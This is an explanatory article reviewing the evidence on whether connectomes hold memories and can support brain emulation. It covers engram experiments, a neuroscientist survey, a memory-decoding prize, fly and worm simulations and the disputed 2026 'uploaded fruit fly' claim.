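The simplest rival theory is that memories are stored in the excitability of neurons. Suppose a neuron gains channels that make it fire at 8 units of input instead of 10. It will now take part in patterns of activity that used to leave it silent, even though none of its synapses has changed. A defender of synaptic storage can reply that excitability is too crude to store details well. A neuron with 5,000 synapses has 5,000 strengths to adjust, while a change in its excitability affects its response to all of them at once. This is a good argument about detailed memories, but excitability may still help determine which neurons become part of a memory. The Purkinje cell experiment that Hayworth treats as an exception is also harder to dismiss, because that cell seemed to learn the timing of a response.

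Other experiments suggest that memories are stored inside the cell nucleus. In 2018 Glanzman's laboratory took RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into untrained slugs. The recipients then withdrew from touch for longer, as if they had been shocked. But this kind of learning is a general increase in a reflex and carries no detail about what happened, so the result is weak evidence that RNA could store the memory of a face or a route. In their review, Abraham, Glanzman and Jones found still no conclusive proof that memories reside at synapses, but also little evidence that any other mechanism is sufficient by itself, especially in mammals.

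In a 2015 experiment, Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues trained mice to fear a chamber, then immediately gave them a drug that blocks protein production. The mice later showed little fear there, and the synapses of their tagged neurons had not strengthened as they usually would. But when the researchers activated those neurons with light, the mice froze. The memory had apparently survived without the stronger synapses. Ryan takes this as a sign that memories lie in the pattern of connections between engram cells. If he is right, a wiring map might hold a memory that synapse sizes do not show.

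Later work suggests that pattern will be harder to find. In 2025 Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues tagged the neurons that were active while mice learned, then used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of the hippocampus. The tagged neurons had no strong preference for connecting with one another, although a simple reading of "cells that fire together wire together" predicts one, and someone reading the map would probably have looked for it first. Learning had still left visible changes. The tagged neurons reached more partners, through terminals that contact several neurons at once, and some individual synapses had grown.

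Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which spines on hippocampal neurons disappeared when the tissue was chilled and returned when it was rewarmed. They suggest that some scientists may doubt whether the position of spines is the only record of memory, since people keep their memories through surgery at very low body temperatures. But the study used isolated brain tissue, and nobody has shown that spines also disappear in cooled patients.

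### What neuroscientists believe

In late 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of whom had published on engrams or related topics and 279 of whom had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Only 45.6 percent agreed that someone with sufficiently advanced science could read a specific, non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain, and 32.1 percent disagreed.

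The static map in the survey's question about reading also included much more than wiring, because it was defined to cover everything down to the states of individual biomolecules. A majority thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some of those molecules. The 45.6 percent figure therefore does not support Seung's slogan or Hayworth's forecast that wiring and synapse sizes will be enough. Even with the molecules included, 46.5 percent of respondents selected recordings of brain activity as something that might also be needed.

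Survey respondents also estimated the chance that a brain successfully preserved with ASC, Hayworth's favored method, would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median was 30 percent among engram researchers and 50 percent in the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that this difference could easily be due to chance.

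For whole brain emulation, the median estimate was 40 percent if the builders had only the preserved brain and general data about the species, and 62 percent if they also had recordings from that animal. The median respondent thought emulation would be as likely as not by 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, by 2065 for a mouse and by 2125 for a human.

These numbers deserve some caution. Only 12.1 percent of the engram researchers and 7.3 percent of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish. Some respondents described their own answers as "wild speculation" in comments. All three researchers behind the survey also have ties to brain preservation. Emil Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preserving people after death, and Andrew McKenzie has published in favor of brain preservation. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote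 a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death* and, according to a Carboncopies Foundation (2025) announcement, hosts a journal club on decoding memories with Hayworth and Koene. The invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so preservation enthusiasts were less likely to select themselves. The wording about an ideal brain preserved without errors probably affected the results more, since it set aside the practical problems that trouble many skeptics.

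### A prize for reading a memory

Hayworth (2019), in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, conceded that the evidence was "nowhere near sufficient" to prove that preserving wiring and spine sizes is enough for uploading. He wants a demonstration rather than opinions, and his Aspirational Neuroscience project now offers $100,000 for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory, or other learned function, from a static map of synaptic connectivity. It also gives $25,000 awards to papers that bring the goal closer.

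Nobody has settled what "non-trivial" means. In 2019 Hayworth's example was a mouse's fear of a sound. By 2023 he admitted that he did not know where to draw the line, only that nobody had crossed it. One panelist that year suggested decoding from a mouse's visual cortex which images it had seen before. Another wanted to go beyond cases in which a stronger synapse simply means a stronger response. In 2025 some panelists proposed counting bits of information. Whether a mouse learned to turn left or right in a maze is one bit, while the order of five obstacles on a course, one of 120 possibilities, is almost seven bits. Counting bits would make results comparable, but the organizers would still have to choose a threshold.

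A member of the 2025 audience proposed a stronger test. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular spot. A researcher would record ten of them in a living mouse, then map their connections and tell a second researcher where one of the cells fires. If the second researcher could work out the other nine locations from the wiring, they would have recovered part of the animal's memory of the room. The person who proposed this thought it might require mapping the whole hippocampus. Another audience member pointed out that place cells fire in different spots in different settings, so the second researcher might also need to know which room the locations were in.

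The panel discussed several obstacles that make such a test difficult today:

- **Proofreading.** Software still makes mistakes when it traces neurons. People have made about 1.5 million corrections to one map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, and one panelist put the share of it they had fully reconstructed at about 2 percent. Another said newer methods could cut the cost a hundredfold.
- **Differences between brains.** Two maps can differ because the animals learned different things, because their brains developed differently, or because of errors in the imaging. With only one or a few maps per species, researchers cannot separate these causes.
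- **Knowing where to look.** A panelist who maps the hippocampus said that scientists have many models of how it stores a route, but do not know exactly which connections to examine.
- **Missing chemistry.** One panelist said that researchers have no idea yet how to deal with neuromodulators. In a fly's main center for learned smells, another speaker added, memories may leave no obvious structural mark at all.

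Several panelists wanted to try anyway, since an experiment would show which of these problems are serious. They have some reason for optimism, because simulations built from the incomplete fly map already reproduce certain innate behaviors. But innate behavior is much the same in every fly, while a learned memory depends on the individual differences that current maps capture least reliably.

The judges assess papers nominated for the smaller awards on how well they fit the challenge and how much they contribute to the field. Zador's laboratory produced two of the papers honored in 2023, and the project gave out four more awards in November 2025. The study behind the cubic-millimeter map was among the 2025 nominees. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, it recorded neurons while a mouse watched images and then traced the connections in the same tissue. The study links wiring to activity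 on an unusually large scale, but it did not decode a memory.

The main prize was still unclaimed in December 2025, and the organizers do not appear to have announced a winner in 2026. After the 2025 meeting, they began writing example studies to make the rules more concrete. All five panelists, including Koene, guessed that someone would decode a non-trivial memory within about five years. Their moderator, Paul Middlebrooks, guessed it would take more than 30 years and offered to bet against them.

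## Is a wiring map enough to build a working copy of a brain?

Researchers haven't managed to read memories from a wiring map, but that doesn't settle whether such a map is enough to build an emulation. Randal Koene thinks researchers must first turn the map into a working model, a step nobody has yet mastered. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) calls this the "functionalization problem" and gives the examples of a worm and a fly, whose complete connectomes researchers have but still need to turn into working models.

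*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from Koene's Carboncopies Foundation, uses a Commodore 64 emulator as its example of a successful emulation. The program recreates the workings of that early home computer closely enough to run its original software. The behaviors an emulation has to reproduce depend on its purpose. For mind uploading, they include thoughts and memories, which an outside observer may not be able to judge.

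*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) shows why correct output is not enough to make a system an emulation. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate that person's style. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

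Koene's project depends on the assumption that, below some level of detail, a builder can replace the brain's machinery without changing the functions that matter. He calls this scale separation. A connectome could supply most of what an emulation needs if that level is neurons and synapses, but it leaves out far too much if the level is individual proteins. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) find the cellular level plausible and see no fundamental obstacle to emulating a particular person. But they assume that emulation is feasible and do not try to prove it.

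### Same wiring, different behavior

A single imaginary neuron shows what a wiring map can leave open. This is an illustration, not a model of a real cell. The neuron has one synapse, onto itself, so its own firing excites it:

τ dr/dt = −r + gwr

Here r is the firing rate, w is the strength of the synapse, and τ sets how fast the neuron reacts. The gain, g, is how strongly the neuron responds to a given input. The term −r makes activity fade, while gwr feeds it back. The solution is r(t) = r(0)e^((gw−1)t/τ), so everything depends on whether gw is below, equal to or above 1. Suppose that w = 1, τ is 10 milliseconds and the neuron starts at 10 spikes per second:

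| Wiring (w) | Gain (g) | Rate after 20 milliseconds | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.7 spikes per second | fades |
| 1 | 1 | 10 spikes per second | persists |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27 spikes per second | grows |

The map is the same in all three cases. The gain depends partly on ion channels, which the map doesn't show.

Small errors can matter too. When gw is below 1, activity fades over roughly τ/(1 − gw). That is one second when gw is 0.99 and half a second when it is 0.98, so an error of about 1 percent halves how long the neuron holds its activity. Hayworth's argument that brains tolerate errors concerned networks that settle into stable patterns. A circuit like this one, which depends on a delicate balance, would tolerate errors much less well.

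Recording the neuron briefly would reveal its gain. Doing this for every neuron in a brain would be hopeless, but Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, found that recording a few neurons can supply much of the missing information. They simulated a "teacher" network that stood in for a real brain, then gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the teacher's gains and other single-neuron settings. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

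The predictions were well above chance, including in networks based on the fly larva's movement circuit and the adult fly's sense of direction. Without the connectome, they failed. The number of recordings needed depended on the network's dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that its activity combines, and not on its size. If 1,000 neurons only produce mixtures of three patterns, a handful of recordings may be enough.

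This is good evidence that wiring and recordings are far more useful together than apart. However, the student used the same equations as the teacher and lacked only some of the numbers in them. Nobody has the full equations for a real brain. The method also needs recordings of a living brain, which a preserved brain can't provide. Hayworth would instead use measurements from other neurons of the same type, which works only if their gains differ little from one person to another.

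### What the fly simulations predict

The best tests so far come from connectome-constrained models of the fruit fly. These are simulated networks whose connections come from a connectome. Researchers assume the other values or fit them to data or a task.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the whole adult fly brain with simple neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage that leaks away over time, fires when the voltage reaches a threshold, and then resets. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis and feed. The model also predicted which neurons would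 trigger feeding, and experiments in living flies supported these predictions. Activating the model's touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae selectively activated a known grooming circuit.

These results are impressive because the simulated neurons were so crude, and they suggest that wiring largely determines some innate responses. But the builders still had to add information that the wiring lacks. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, points out that mistakes in identifying neurotransmitters carry over into the simulation, and that nobody knows exactly how the number of synapses relates to the strength of a connection. It describes such a model as a twin of the wiring, running in one assumed state, rather than a twin of the living brain.

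Another way to find missing values is to use knowledge of what a circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathway. They fixed the connections according to the connectome and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. They did this 50 times and compared the resulting models with 26 experimental studies. The models' predictions largely agreed with the recordings from those studies, although the training used no recordings of neurons.

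This result is less encouraging for uploading than it looks, because nobody can define the task of a circuit that holds one person's memories the way engineers can define motion detection. The model was also based on a template of the circuit, so it represented a typical fly, not a particular one.

In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) measured how 91 types of cell in the fly's visual system respond to images and compared the responses with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were good for which orientation of an edge or bar a cell prefers, but poor for how large an area of the visual field it responds to. Cells with similar connections also did not reliably behave alike. A few strong inputs had a disproportionate influence, so a model builder may gain more by measuring those accurately than by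 tracing every weak connection.

*Linking structure and function* (2025), a comment in *Nature Methods*, takes a more optimistic view of the fly work as a whole, concluding that fly maps already show that function can be predicted from structure. That is true of some functions, but an emulation also has to get the others right.

### Chemistry and the unfinished worm

Cornelia Bargmann, who had defended the usefulness of the worm's wiring diagram at the Seung–Movshon debate, also co-wrote one of the main arguments that such diagrams are insufficient. In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), she and Eve Marder, who studies the small circuits that move a crab's stomach, drew on invertebrates whose wiring was already known. Neuromodulators can change neurons' excitability and the strength of their synapses, so one circuit can produce several rhythms. Signals can also take parallel routes,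 some through electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells. Electrical synapses are harder to spot in electron microscope images than chemical ones. On this view, a connectome shows many potential circuits, and the brain's chemical state helps determine which is active.

For the imaginary neuron, this means g is no longer a fixed number that a builder can look up for each type of cell. It changes with hunger, sleep or fear, and an emulation needs the rules for those changes. Hayworth's fallback argument, that a well-preserved brain would still contain the relevant molecules, doesn't help a builder who has only the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still largely omit neuromodulation, and that nobody knows how much electrical synapses matter for a faithful emulation.

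Even a small wiring map, like that of the worm *C. elegans*, can leave out much of what a modeler needs. The basic diagram does not show whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Many of the worm's neurons also respond in a graded way rather than with on-off pulses. Recordings of neural activity help, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's settings, because many combinations of settings can produce the same activity. They recommend switching individual neurons on and off to see how the others respond. Data on wiring and activity from the same individual animal are also extremely rare.

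Recent models reproduce particular behaviors or parts of the worm's nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, models a core group of neurons that help control movement, including their chemical and electrical synapses. Each core neuron has its own adjustable bias. The model explains only this part of the brain, and it takes the activity of other neurons from recordings of real worms.

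This slow progress does not prove that emulating a worm is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a lack of effort may be part of the reason. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* suggested that scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal within several years.

### Choosing the level of detail

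Since nobody knows which details matter, Linssen and Koene propose choosing them by testing. Adding detail to a model takes more computing, storage or work. Halving the time step of a simulation roughly doubles the computing needed, but too long a step can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Storing one value for each of 100 trillion synapses takes 800 terabytes at 64-bit precision and 100 terabytes at 8-bit. Builders also have to decide how many compartments to divide each neuron into, which molecules to include, and how much effort to spend on correcting the map. Linssen and Koene warn that synapses missed during tracing could erase or distort a person's memories.

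They want two kinds of test to guide these choices. The first compares the activity of the simulated network with that of a real brain, including how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, and which cells fire together. In the second, the emulation takes standard psychological tests and answers questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the original person rather than to score well, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

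Linssen and Koene consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. There is no agreed set of tests or passing score. Because the experience of being uploaded might itself change someone's personality, they suggest testing soon after the procedure. This approach is sensible, but it requires something to compare the emulation with. For a person whose brain was stored long ago, that would be whatever records exist from their life.

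Researchers face a similar problem today because there is no real brain whose structure and function they know completely. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Research* calls the step from brain data to model settings "Translation" and says examples of it are almost nonexistent. Koene's answer is a competition that uses artificial brains. As Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* explains, software grows virtual brain tissue containing a circuit with a known function and produces the images a microscope would have taken of it. Contestants try to rebuild the working circuit from these images. The organizers can then score the rebuilt circuit's structure, activity and behavior against the correct answer and tell contestants where they went wrong.

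The first levels are simple and later ones add complications, which should expose methods that don't work. But a method that succeeds could still fail on real tissue, because the virtual brains contain only the mechanisms their designers knew to include. In December 2025 the Carboncopies Foundation said the challenge was close to launching.

### The "uploaded" fruit fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate while a simulated brain flickered beside it. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, said that the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics drove the behavior. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We’ve uploaded a fruit fly," and millions of people saw the claim.

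The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Shiu himself is Eon's head of engineering. The system repeated the same loop every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar or dust, activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
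2. The activity spread through the simulated connectome.
3. Eon read the activity of a few selected output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body.
4. Controllers in the body model turned those signals into movement, which changed what the fly sensed next.

The connectome and the controllers therefore did different jobs:

| Behavior | What the brain model supplied | What happened in the body model |
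|---|---|---|
| Walking | Signals for forward speed and turning | Controllers trained to imitate real flies coordinated the legs |
| Grooming | A signal to groom the antennae | A controller produced the leg movements |
| Feeding | Activity in a motor neuron for the proboscis | The body performed the feeding movement |
| Escape | Activity in neurons linked to escape | Nothing, because Eon had not yet connected this behavior |

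A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups. Eon did not simulate the nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord and turns these neurons' signals into leg movements. Eon compared its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It also called the simulated fly's visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'", because it had little effect on the fly's behavior. The simulation largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Eon cautioned that the demonstration did not prove that structure alone could recover a fly's whole range of behavior.

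Koene's foundation objected that the body model could hide the brain model's errors. A controller that can already produce walking can turn even a badly timed signal into a convincing step, and a random signal might also produce movement that looks like a fly's. The environment may also have been so simple that the simulated fly had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation wanted evidence from inside the brain model, such as signs that its neurons reproduce the activity a living fly uses as a compass, and that the model contains something specific to one individual.

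Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, one of the researchers behind the survey on memory, pointed out that a script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would produce a very similar video. Hayworth also called the video misleading. Andregg responded that uploading has different levels, but Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that, by this standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. The critics are right to object to the word "upload". The brain model linked sensations to suitable commands, as it had in Shiu's earlier work, but the video added little evidence that the model worked like a fly's brain.

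Accounts of how Eon joined the brain to the body conflict. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says that the company used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts an artificial neural network by rewarding successful behavior. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasts Eon's approach with projects that rely on that technique. Eon's post says that the walking controllers learned by imitation and that the team chose the links between brain and body by hand. It mentions reinforcement learning only as an alternative and as part of another group's fly model that Eon did not use. The post is the more direct source, though outsiders could not check it against published code. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

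### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington released a deliberately absurd counterexample. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They kept the worm network fixed and used deep reinforcement learning to train artificial networks that translated between it and the body. The virtual fly walked, even though worms have no legs.

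The result shows that realistic movement is poor evidence for a realistic brain when a trainable network sits between the brain and the body. It applies less directly to Eon, if Eon did set its links by hand. It applies more directly to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, in which Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had used the fly connectome as the layout of a neural network and trained the network by reinforcement learning to move a virtual fly. The network handled several kinds of movement reliably. This shows that a network with a fly's wiring can learn to control a fly's body, but not that a living fly's neurons do it the same way.

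Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning happened in the added networks. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out that the team had not tested this, and asked it to replace the connectome with a random network or shuffle its connections. One reviewer noted that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm, and doubted that the method would work as easily for visual navigation. The same reviewer asked how the team could have recognized that a model was meaningless if it had not already known that the brain came from the wrong animal.
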